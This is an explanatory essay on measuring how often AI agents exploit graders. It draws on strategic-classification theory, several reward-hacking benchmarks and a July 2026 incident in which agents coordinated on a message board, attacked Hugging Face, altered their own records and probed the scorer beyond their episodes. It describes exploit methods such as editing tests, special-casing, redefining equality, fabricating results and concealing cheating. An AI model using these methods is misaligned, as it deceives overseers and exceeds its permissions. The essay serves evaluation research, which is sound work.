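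The model first guessed only which benchmark it was facing, then got the exact knowledge from material it knew to look for because of that guess. Neither step required access to the grader. The second was much harder, with two successes in eighteen attempts. An evaluator who had listed only the files in the agent's environment would have missed both steps.

These attempts had little effect on the overall score. In a correction to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, which describes the model and its test results, Anthropic reported that a better detection method had flagged 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent BrowseComp test. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, and the agents still got 8 of the 11 right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the single-agent test, the new method flagged three more unintended solutions. Anthropic marked them wrong without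 rerunning them, which also lowered that score by 0.24 points.

The 8 problems complicate the claim that the agents were best-responding. On a problem an agent can solve honestly, an exploit is the better choice only if it saves enough effort to outweigh the drawback of violating a norm, or if the agent underestimates its own chances. One rerun does not show that honest work would reliably succeed, and the agents may have tried it for a long time before turning to anything else. Still, the exploit was not always the only thing that would have worked.

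An agent may also have prior knowledge of the task. MirrorCode uses open-source programs, so a model may have seen the original source code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Models had rewritten several programs that showed no such signs. They had also failed on some that did, so having seen a program evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can reproduce it.

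### Best response to a rule one cannot see

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* models strategic classification when the rule is hidden. Contestant sees a sample of other people's features and the verdicts they received, estimates Jury's rule from it, and best-responds to the estimate. The paper's real-life example is SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company with a secret formula. Volunteers donated their own credit records so that others could try to reconstruct the formula.

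A small error in estimating the rule can affect many people's results, because people who best-respond stop exactly at the boundary, where a small error matters most. In the earlier example, the pass mark is 60, moving up one point takes effort worth 0.5, and a pass is worth 10, so everyone who starts between 40 and 60 moves up to 60. Suppose that starting scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that applicants estimate the mark at 59. The true and estimated rules give different results for only the 1% of starting scores between 59 and 60. Yet nearly everyone who would have moved to 60 now stops at 59 and fails, and those who start between 59 and 60 also fail because they see no need to move. Altogether, 20% of applicants fail who would have passed if they had known the rule. The paper calls this larger group the enlargement set and the resulting change in Jury's error rate the price of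 opacity.

If the applicants had guessed 61 instead, the harm would have been small. Those who start between 40 and 41 would give up, because reaching 61 would seem not worth the effort, and the rest would pass with up to one point more than they needed. So an agent that knows its estimate may be wrong should aim above that estimate.

The agents in "Strategic Classification in the Dark" do not do this, since they treat their estimate as the truth. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, give agents a probability for each rule that the designer might be using. An agent with features x then chooses the x′ that maximises

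Pr[h(x′) = 1] − c(x, x′)

where h is a rule drawn from the agent's beliefs and the rest of the notation is as before. The designer may announce, truthfully, that the rule belongs to some smaller set. The agent then drops the rules outside that set and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1.

Suppose an applicant starts at 50 and thinks the pass mark is equally likely to be 58, 60 or 62, with costs and benefits as before. Moving to 58 passes only if the mark is 58, and nets 3.3 − 4 = −0.7 on average. Moving to 60 nets 6.7 − 5 = 1.7, and moving to 62 nets 10 − 6 = 4. The applicant therefore goes to 62, two points above the true mark. An applicant who starts at 41 stays put, because reaching 62 would cost 10.5, more than the benefit of 10, and the lower targets are too unlikely to pass to be worth their cost. If the school then announces that the mark is not 62, both applicants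 go to exactly 60. Their behavior changes because they know more about the mark, not because they have become more strategic.

*The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) calls agents who take a noisy signal at face value naive, and contrasts them with Bayesian agents, who weigh it against their prior beliefs. This distinction helps in interpreting an AI agent's behaviour. An agent that doesn't know what the grader checks may be best-responding when it tests its code on many more cases than the visible tests contain, or when it satisfies both the specification and a test it suspects the grader runs. Such behaviour can also look like wasted effort or honesty.

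An agent that is unsure of its grader's rule can't be expected to best-respond perfectly, because Cohen and colleagues prove that computing the best response is intractable in general. They give efficient methods for special cases, such as linear rules with few features, but a test suite is not much like a linear rule. Their model also assumes that the agent assigns some probability to the rule actually in use. They justify this by arguing that agents form their beliefs by watching the designer apply the same rule in the past. That is plausible for loan applicants whose lender has a long history, but much less so for a model facing a new grader.

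A model whose idea of graders comes from training may be closer to the agents in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), which cannot see the current rule and instead respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. Such an agent can be fully strategic and still do the wrong thing whenever the grader changes. An observer may find it almost impossible to distinguish this agent from one that repeats a habit.

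### The July 2026 incident

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is the extreme case of agents working to learn how an evaluation would score them. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a security benchmark in which an agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into this way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with varying budgets and meant to isolate them from one another.

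Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had a task they could not complete honestly, so they could either use an exploit or report failure.

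The agents found an exploit in under four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. They worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, which are the expected answers, so any of them could produce the exact flag for its own task. One agent confirmed the method against a real flag. Wijk and colleagues conclude that an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flag it produced.

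The agents on the board believed otherwise. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would also check each agent's transcript and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in an unintended way. They had also read in the task instructions that other approaches would fail. But OpenAI had not implemented any such check of the transcripts. The agents thought the scorer would look for the first place the correct flag appeared in a transcript, so some warned newcomers not to look at the flag.

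Agents spent much of the following days trying to defeat this imaginary check. They tried to substitute easier targets, interfere with the scoring, and alter the record of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts contain altered records, though as far as Wijk and colleagues could see, the alterations were all small tests. Agents attacked Hugging Face as part of the same effort, to find material that might reveal how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer, and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. The main motive was understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60, and finding solutions or records for about 30. These numbers are approximate because an AI model did the sorting and the investigators did not check it closely.

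Knowing whether an agent that submitted the generated flag got a pass would have settled the matter, but no agent could learn this for itself because the scorer ran only after the final submission, when the agent's episode was over. Some agents therefore arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had stopped. The best result Wijk and colleagues could trace was the beginning of the command that starts the scorer. They found one later, more ambitious attempt but could not determine how it ended.

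Another invented case shows how much effort such information can be worth. A pass is worth 10 units of effort, and the agent puts the chance of a transcript check at 90%. Submitting the flag passes only if there is no check, so the agent gives it an expected value of 1. Staging a solution that looks legitimate takes 1 unit of effort and works 30% of the time, with or without a check, so it is worth 2. If the agent could find out whether the check exists, it would submit the flag in the 10% of cases without one and stage a solution in the rest, for an average of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The agent would therefore value the information at 0.8 units. In fact there is no check and the flag is certain to pass, so the true gain is 10 − 2 = 8. An agent with a confident false belief will undervalue the information that would correct it unless effort matters very little to it, and many of these agents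 had budgets that let them run for days.

The agents on the board did badly against the grader that OpenAI actually used, because they had the winning action and avoided it. Some of them did reason much as the theory predicts, but about the grader they believed they faced. One agent considered interfering with the scoring of its own task. It estimated that this would help in fewer than 5% of cases and carried a risk of failure of perhaps more than 20%, and it dropped the plan shortly before submitting.

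Other behaviour was not a best response even to the grader the agents believed they had. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own episodes, in order to help the other agents. Some reasoned that they had already disqualified themselves and so had nothing to lose, which is consistent with best response. Others had large budgets left and gave them up under pressure from the group. Many of those who joined the attack had no clear idea how it would help them pass and only hoped to find something useful. What most of them would have submitted is also unclear, because a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, probably for an external reason.

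The board also matters because it let agents in hundreds of episodes share their findings while those episodes were still running, much as the German volunteers pooled their credit records. Normally, an agent's own budget and submissions limit what it can learn in one episode. Here, an agent that arrived on the third day could know what others had taken two days to find out, even though no gradient update took place within the episodes.

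### An inventory for the evaluator

An evaluator can record all this in a short table before the first episode. The table below covers the current version of MirrorCode, based on Epoch AI's description, and ExploitGym as the agents on the board encountered it, based on the findings of Wijk and colleagues.

| Question | MirrorCode | ExploitGym, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agent read? | Documentation and the visible tests | The task instructions and the benchmark's paper; by unintended routes, the internet and other agents' messages |
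| What can it query, and how often? | The original program on any input, and its score on the visible tests, repeatedly within the session | Its score only once, after the episode ends; other agents at any time |
| What can it guess? | The kind of inputs in the hidden tests; perhaps some source code remembered from training | How the benchmark generates flags (correct); that the scorer reads transcripts (wrong) |
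| What does an exploit need that the agent lacks? | The hidden inputs, or access to the scoring environment | Nothing |

The first row should list what the agent can reach, which may be more than the designer meant to show it. Instructing an agent to break the grader, as in Epoch AI's trial, is a good way to find anything extra. The agent will not find everything, so if it finds nothing, the evaluator should lower the estimate of p(a) for exploits but not set it to zero.

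For queries, the evaluator should record the number of submissions, what each one returns (a total score, a bare pass or fail, an error message), and whether the submission is a program that runs where it could access the tests. If agents run in parallel and share any service, the submission count should cover all of them.

Guesses are the hardest to list, because they depend on the model. It helps to search for public information about the benchmark, including papers, code and copies of the answers, and to assume that a model with internet access can find it too. The evaluator should then note where the public description differs from the grader in use. For each difference, the evaluator should make two predictions, one for an agent that knows the real grader and one for an agent that believes the description. In July, the first prediction would have been that agents with impossible tasks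 submit the generated flag within hours, and the second that they use their remaining budget to make the flag look legitimate.

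## Measure how often agents take an available exploit

To check a prediction such as "the agent will exploit this grader in most episodes", an evaluator has to count exploits. Ordinary scores aren't enough, because special-cased code can also get full marks. Researchers have therefore built evaluations that distinguish exploits from real solutions. Some use tasks that are impossible to pass honestly, so every pass is an exploit. Others leave the grader's files within the agent's reach and log what it does with them, or hold back a second set of tests to see whether work that passes the first set also passes the second.

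### When no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, so that they contradict the written specification. LiveCodeBench consists of short algorithmic puzzles, and SWE-bench consists of bugs in real software projects with many files. In the "one-off" version of a problem, a single test requires the wrong output. For example, one puzzle is to write a function that counts certain integers in a range. For the range in one test, the right answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a copy that requires a different result, so a program that always gives the same output for the same input cannot pass both.

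Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran each altered test on the benchmark's official fix and on the untouched code, and discarded the test if either one passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off tests and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions, so the researchers did not check its altered tests this way.

The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on what had failed. They were instructed not to modify the tests and, if a test was flawed, to stop and explain why instead of writing code to get past it. In the payoff formula, p(a) is zero for honest work here, so the agents can only exploit the tests or report the problem.

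GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench problems, 54% of the conflicting ones, and 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. On the one-off SWE-bench problems, o3 and three Claude models passed between 39% and 70%. GPT-4.1 passed so few conflicting problems that the researchers had only 13 of its exploits to classify.

The prompt's wording affected exploit rates much more on the short LiveCodeBench puzzles than on SWE-bench. GPT-5 exploited 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems with a loose prompt and 1% with the strict one, while o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On SWE-bench, the same kind of change lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. As in Ozer and Nti's experiment, the exploit rate depended on both the model and the prompt.

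Strict instructions worked on puzzles but hardly at all on real software, perhaps because a contradiction is easier to miss in a large project, where an agent may take the test as the more precise statement of what the developer wants. A pass proves that the code violates the specification, but not that the agent knew this. A small number of passes also aren't exploits. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, passes fell to nearly zero, and most of those left seemed to come from agents that had written unusually tolerant code.

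The models also differed in method. On the conflicting SWE-bench problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each in more than 14% of their exploits: editing tests, special-casing them, redefining "equal" so that every comparison succeeds, and counting calls to a function so that it returns a different result for the same input the second time. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in over 79% of their exploits. This is odd for an agent that minimises norm violations, because the instructions expressly forbade editing the tests, and the other methods at least complied with the letter of that rule. Ozer and Nti saw the opposite pattern on small tasks, perhaps because special-casing takes less work there than in a large project.

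### When the agent could do the task honestly

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, most of which have honest solutions. In an impossible task, by contrast, an exploit is the only way to pass. Each agent got a folder with the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test inputs with their expected outputs, and the script that runs the tests. The agent had ten minutes and could read, edit or run anything in the folder. The researchers held back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents.

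They then sorted the problems by whether the tests were fair. In nine problems, the tests contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several correct answers. One of these problems asks for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but for one input the tests accept only 20250126 and 1, which nobody could guess. The counts below follow from the percentages in the November 2025 version.

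| Agent | Exploits, 145 fair problems | Heuristic solutions, 145 fair problems | Exploits, 9 unfair problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Together, the three agents used an exploit in 5 of 435 attempts at fair problems and in 9 of 27 attempts at unfair ones. Both kinds of problem had the same files and the same ways to tamper with them, and only the chance of succeeding honestly differed. The payoff formula predicts this switch between an easy and a hard task, though nine unfair problems is a very small sample.

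The measured exploit rate can depend heavily on whether heuristic solutions, shown in the middle column, count as exploits. A heuristic solution is code that works for some inputs and returns a guess for the rest. One of Claude Code's programs solved small cases by brute force and printed 0 for all large ones, with a comment that the answer to most large test cases was probably 0. Gabor and colleagues classify heuristic solutions as misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking, since they could also be honest best efforts. Counting heuristic solutions as exploits would raise Claude Code's rate on fair problems from 2% to 23%.

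Held-out tests were poor at detecting exploits. Six of Claude Code's solutions to fair problems passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. These were one exploit, three heuristics, and two honest attempts. Honest attempts failed held-out tests when they missed an unusual case or ran too slowly on a large input. Claude Code's other two exploits also failed the visible tests, so comparing the two sets of results did not single them out. Three of its heuristics passed both sets because the test cases for one problem were badly distributed. A language model judge did much better on the fair problems, and the researchers reviewed every flagged case by hand.

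### When the exploit only saves work

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures this on longer jobs: building a data pipeline, searching server logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing a dataset from scattered files. Each job has six steps, which an agent can attempt separately or in a chain. The prompt mentions neither evaluation nor monitoring. The benchmark follows the common practice of keeping the scoring script and its supporting files in the same workspace as the task, and has no planted exploits. Fixed rules classify each logged episode, and a grader outside the workspace recomputes the results.

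In one episode, o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. It listed the directory, found an index that the grader used, and copied the answers from it in two calls. When Thaman removed the index, o3 solved the task honestly, so it didn't need the exploit to pass, though the exploit had saved it about six tool calls.

In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the submission checker, worked out that the checker never opens the model file, and handed in an empty file with invented figures. This was a good response to the grader R1-Zero could see, but the real grader decided its score by recomputing results on hidden data. The agents on the message board in July 2026 made the opposite mistake and prepared for a check that did not exist.

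Thaman ran 13 models on a standard and a hard variant of each step. Hard variants have more data, tighter limits on time and memory, and stricter checks. The success rates below come from the main run, which also produced the exploit rates for the standard variants.

| Model | Success (%) | Exploit rate, standard (%) | Exploit rate, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
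| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 84.8 | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

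The confidence intervals that Thaman reports imply roughly 275 scored items per model, so a rate below 1% reflects about two exploits. The order within the top six rows is therefore not meaningful, but the gap between those rows and the bottom five is reliable. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining data, but V3's later training relied mainly on imitation and R1-Zero's on reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's much higher rate suggests that reinforcement learning increases exploitation, although other differences in their training after pretraining could also explain it.

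Among models whose reasoning is visible, 72% of exploit episodes contained an explicit reason for the exploit, usually worded as an ordinary remark about efficiency. One agent noted that checking a metadata folder first would be "much more efficient than scanning hundreds of megabytes of raw logs". Another wrote that, given the time limit, it should prioritise a valid submission and could generate plausible figures. These remarks are mainly about effort and the chance of a pass, which are terms in the payoff formula, and rarely about norms. They are evidence that the agents noticed what they were doing and made some comparison. They don't prove that the comparison caused the action, since a model's written reasoning can leave out what actually influenced it. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have missed the remaining 28% of exploits.

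Simple changes to the environment removed most of the exploits. Thaman cut access to unneeded files, randomised intermediate outputs, verified each step, and protected the grader with stricter boundaries. Across all models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a drop of 5.7 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 6.6). Of the individual changes, stricter boundaries lowered the rate most, to 3.8%, and randomised outputs lowered it least, to 5.2%. Task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Success would probably have fallen further if agents had mainly exploited tasks they could not do, at least where the real grader had accepted the exploits. Most agents probably used exploits to save work, as o3 did with the log.

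### Comparing the hard variants with a cost-weighing agent

All 13 models in Thaman's table exploited more often on the hard variants than on the standard ones, and their average rate doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%. Successful honest solutions also took nearly twice as many tool calls, with a median of 23 on hard variants and 12 on standard ones. For models that never exploited on the standard variants, the increase is too small to be significant by itself, but chance is unlikely to explain an increase in all 13 models.

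An agent that weighs effort against reward should also exploit more often on the hard variant, but the increase should be much larger. In the earlier easy task, the agent's honest work succeeds 90% of the time and takes 3 units of effort. If those 3 units are 12 tool calls, the 23 calls on the hard variant take 5.75 units. If the chance of success stays at 90%, honest work nets 6 on the standard variant, as before, but only 9 − 5.75 = 3.25 on the hard one, while the exploit nets 4 on both. This agent should go from never exploiting to always exploiting, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8% and R1-Zero from 13.9% to 22.3%.

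One way to reconcile the two is to let the norm cost vary from episode to episode. With these invented values, the exploit beats honest work when the norm cost is below 3 on the standard variant and below 5.75 on the hard one. R1-Zero's rates would then mean that its norm cost was below 3 in about 14% of episodes, between 3 and 5.75 in another 8%, and higher in the rest. But this explanation would fit almost any pair of rates in which the hard variant's was higher.

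Agents may also come across the exploits by accident. An agent that works for twice as long has more chances to stumble on one. Thaman says that the available exploits are the same in both variants, but the hard ones contain more decoy files, some of which an agent may open by accident. Running each task many times would help decide between these explanations. An average of 22% could come from an agent that always exploits 22% of the tasks and never the rest, which is how a best responder behaves if its tasks differ in difficulty. It could also come from an agent that exploits every task about one time in five, which looks more like chance.

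Agents also used exploits more often in longer chains, with a low rate at one or two steps and a sharp rise to an average of 8.1% at five. The fifth step is the first whose result the agent cannot check for itself, so its confidence in honest work may drop there. But Thaman ran only five chains of each length per model, so the 8.1% amounts to about five chains in total.

### Rates in December 2026

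All of these models are old by now. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

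| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

Exploit rates differ greatly between models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash behave so differently that knowing an agent is a "frontier model" doesn't help a grader designer predict how often it will cheat. Small differences in the table are less informative because the estimates are uncertain. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may or may not cheat more often than the two OpenAI models.

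Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. It pays for these public evaluations itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private ones to AI developers. Its definition of cheating covers more than exploiting a grader. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This is bad work and possibly dangerous, but it might come from carelessness about other people's files rather than interest in a score.

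A low average is also weak evidence of how agents will behave when the set-up makes an exploit look acceptable. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) told agents from six frontier models that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work, 33% of the agents cheated. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

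### Capability works in both directions

The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models will exploit more or less. In ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally exploited more, although the newer Claude models exploited less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. METR's record cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol also suggests that exploitation rises with capability. In EvilGenie, however, exploit rates fell as Anthropic's reasoning models improved, and there was no clear trend over time across all developers. Two OpenAI models released in November 2026 had the two lowest rates in Gray Swan's table.

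Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) conclude in *SpecBench* that there is improvement. They give agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents see tests that check each feature separately, but not the held-out tests, which combine features. For a database, the visible tests cover joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, while a held-out test might need both in one query. The specification already requires these combinations, so the study treats the difference between the pass rates on visible and held-out tests as a measure of reward hacking.

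Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, and stronger models had smaller gaps. The gap grew with task size, and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Giving agents more rounds of revision did not reliably shrink the gap, and the worst cases often got worse.

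A large gap can come from either exploitation or poor programming, so the gap is not an exploit rate. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorised answers to the tests, which is a clear exploit. But an agent that builds each feature in good faith and fails to make them work together also ends up with a large gap. Weaker models are worse programmers, which may be the only reason their gaps are larger, so SpecBench is weak evidence that stronger models exploit less.

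Much of the remaining conflict disappears if capability has two effects. A stronger model is more likely to succeed honestly, which makes exploits less attractive, but it is also better at finding and carrying them out. ImpossibleBench makes honest success impossible, so only the second effect can operate and stronger models exploit more. On a fixed set of solvable problems, the first effect can dominate, so stronger models can exploit less often. Gabor and colleagues accordingly warn that the decline they saw may mean only that exploits have moved to harder tasks.

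Training affects exploit rates beyond both effects. In Thaman's table, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same success rate, 87.9% and 88.5%, yet o3 exploited 11.8% of the time and Opus 4.5 never did. Giving two models the same tasks favours the stronger one, so an evaluator comparing them should give each model tasks that it solves honestly about half the time, much as Barkan and colleagues did with their contracts.

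### False alarms, misses and unclear instructions

When exploits are rare, most of a judge's flags can be false. Suppose a judge catches seven in eight exploits and wrongly flags 2% of honest episodes. An agent that exploits in 8 of 1,000 episodes will get about 7 correct flags and 20 false ones, so its measured rate will be 2.7% when its true rate is 0.8%. With the same judge, an agent whose true rate is 63% would have a measured rate of about 56%. Because the judge overstates low rates and understates high ones, it makes agents look more alike than they are.

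Real judges can be worse than this invented one. In ImpossibleBench, language models that monitored the transcripts caught 86 to 89% of exploits on the short puzzles but only 42 to 65% on SWE-bench. Long episodes are harder still. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta researchers of 169 transcripts of AI agents doing research. The transcripts average 264 commands, and judges have to find the cheat, which is typically a single command. Judges are scored out of 100 by F1, which combines the share of their flags that are correct with the share of cheats they find. Claude Opus 5 did best with 64.88, and all but one of the other judges scored below 53. Some flagged many normal commands, while others raised few false alarms but missed many cheats.

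Reviewing every flagged episode can remove false alarms but can't find missed exploits. Thaman checked 50 flagged episodes by hand and found three false alarms, all borderline, and found no missed exploits in 50 unflagged episodes. Zero out of 50 is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to 7%, which would more than double the average exploit rate because most episodes are unflagged. Asking agents whether they cheated is no substitute for checking, because they may not admit it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

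Another solution is to plant exploits that leave a trace a program can detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for a leading benchmark of command-line tasks, so counting the exploits requires neither a judge nor a human reader. The count covers only planted exploits, so detecting any others requires another method.

No detector can help if the task doesn't make clear what counts as cheating. In a chess experiment in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026), the prompt told GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess", and a strong chess program was available in the environment. Astra used the program in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never disclosed it. Hoang then added a file that defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning. In all five new games, Astra read the definition first, did not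 use the chess program, and lost. With only five games, the true rate of using the program could still be as high as 52%, but the drop from 20 out of 20 is far too large to be luck.

An agent that cared only about winning would have used the chess program despite a clear rule against it. So Astra either originally thought the program was allowed, or knew that using it was an exploit but was unwilling to break a clear rule. Its silence about the program is weak evidence against the first explanation, since an agent that thinks a tool is permitted has no reason to hide it, though it may also see no reason to mention it. Before counting anything, the evaluator should write down which actions the instructions rule out and ask a few people who haven't seen the results whether they agree. The evaluator should put episodes on which they disagree in a separate column.

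### Why an agent passes up an exploit

An exploit rate below 100% can mean that the agent did not notice the exploit, could not carry it out, judged it not worth the effort, or declined it. These explanations have very different implications for the next model or prompt, so a single percentage is not enough.

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator gives an agent the same hard task 100 times. Honest work rarely succeeds, but a script has confirmed that exploiting a flaw in the grader works every time and takes little effort. An agent that only maximized its score and minimized its effort would use the exploit in all 100 episodes.

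| What happened | Episodes |
|---|---|
| No sign that the agent noticed the flaw | 30 |
| Noticed it and judged it not worth the effort | 18 |
| Noticed it and declined because of the instructions | 15 |
| Tried to exploit it and failed | 12 |
| Exploited it successfully | 25 |

The rate of successful exploits is 25%, and the rate of attempts is 37%. For a share p̂ of n episodes, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval of

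(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With p̂ = 0.25 and n = 100, this comes to 17.5% to 34.3%. For attempts, it is 28% to 47%.

The formula assumes the episodes are independent. If the evaluator had instead run 20 different tasks five times each, the five runs of one task would tend to have similar outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, 100 episodes carry about as much information as 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 33 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 13% to 42%. Adding tasks would narrow the interval much faster than repeating the same tasks more times.

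The agent fell short of the score-maximising response in 75 episodes. In 30 of these it apparently lacked the knowledge to do better, and in 12 it lacked the skill. In 18 it overestimated the effort the exploit required, which the script had shown to be small. If the exploit had required a lot of effort, passing it up would have been the best response.

Whether the 15 refusals were best responses depends on what counts as payoff. They could be if the payoff includes a penalty for breaking norms. But the agent attempted the exploit in 37 other episodes of the same task with the same prompt, and no fixed penalty can explain both results. Either the penalty varied, or the agent saw its options differently from one episode to the next.

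The evaluator can sort the episodes partly from logs, which show whether the agent opened the file that contains the flaw and whether it tried to exploit it. To tell whether an agent declined because the exploit was "not worth it" or "not allowed", the evaluator must rely mostly on the agent's reasoning, which may be incomplete. An agent that notices the flaw but doesn't mention it will be counted among the 30. Some of the 15 that declined might have failed if they had tried. Instructing a fresh copy of the agent to use the exploit, as Epoch AI did with MirrorCode, gives a separate estimate of skill.

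The breakdown can support a rough forecast. Suppose the next model always notices the flaw and otherwise behaves as this one did in the 70 episodes where it noticed. It would exploit the flaw in 25/70, or 36%, of episodes. If it also never botched an attempt, the figure would be 37/70, or 53%. Both improvements come with ordinary progress in reading and writing code, so an evaluator who sees 25% today, with most of the shortfall due to unnoticed flaws and botched attempts, should plan for about twice that.

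## Change the grader and see whether behaviour follows

Changing the grader can show whether an agent is best-responding or following a fixed habit. If the change makes a different action best, a best responder will switch to it, while an agent with a fixed habit will act as before. Even a very high exploit rate under one grader is not enough to show that an agent best-responds, because a fixed habit would produce it too.

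Some experiments already include a small change of this kind. For example, Thaman removed the index that o3 had copied from, and Ozer and Nti announced a human auditor. Their results are hints at most, because a change must be designed with some care to support firm conclusions.

### What makes the change a fair test

The new grader has to change the best response, and even a much stricter grader may not do that. In the earlier hard task, the exploit netted 4 and reporting failure netted 0. If a second set of tests catches the exploit 30% of the time, the agent loses 30% of a pass worth 10. The exploit then nets 4 − 3 = 1, which still beats 0, so a best responder keeps exploiting as often as before. An evaluator who expected the rate to drop would wrongly attribute the behaviour to habit. Reporting failure becomes the better choice only once the tests catch more than 40% of exploits. Evaluators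 can avoid this mistake by calculating the payoff of every action under both graders in advance, and by choosing graders different enough that a moderate error in the norm cost would not change the prediction.

The agent must also be able to find out about the change. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave frontier models unfamiliar programming problems in an environment hardened so that the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover the answer. Models looked through the project's version history for the official fix, inspected the version-control database directly, and searched the file system for a newer copy of the source code or for hidden tests. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak the answer.

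That may well be right, but an agent that doesn't know about the hardening might have good reason to search. If a pass is worth 10 units of effort and a quick search takes 1, then searching is worthwhile, leaving norms aside, whenever the chance of finding the answer is above 10%. The attempts clustered on the hardest problems, where honest work is worth least. This fits a best response, though a habit of looking for the answer when stuck would produce the same pattern. A more informative version of the experiment would truthfully tell half the agents that the environment does not contain the answer. A best responder that believed this would stop searching.

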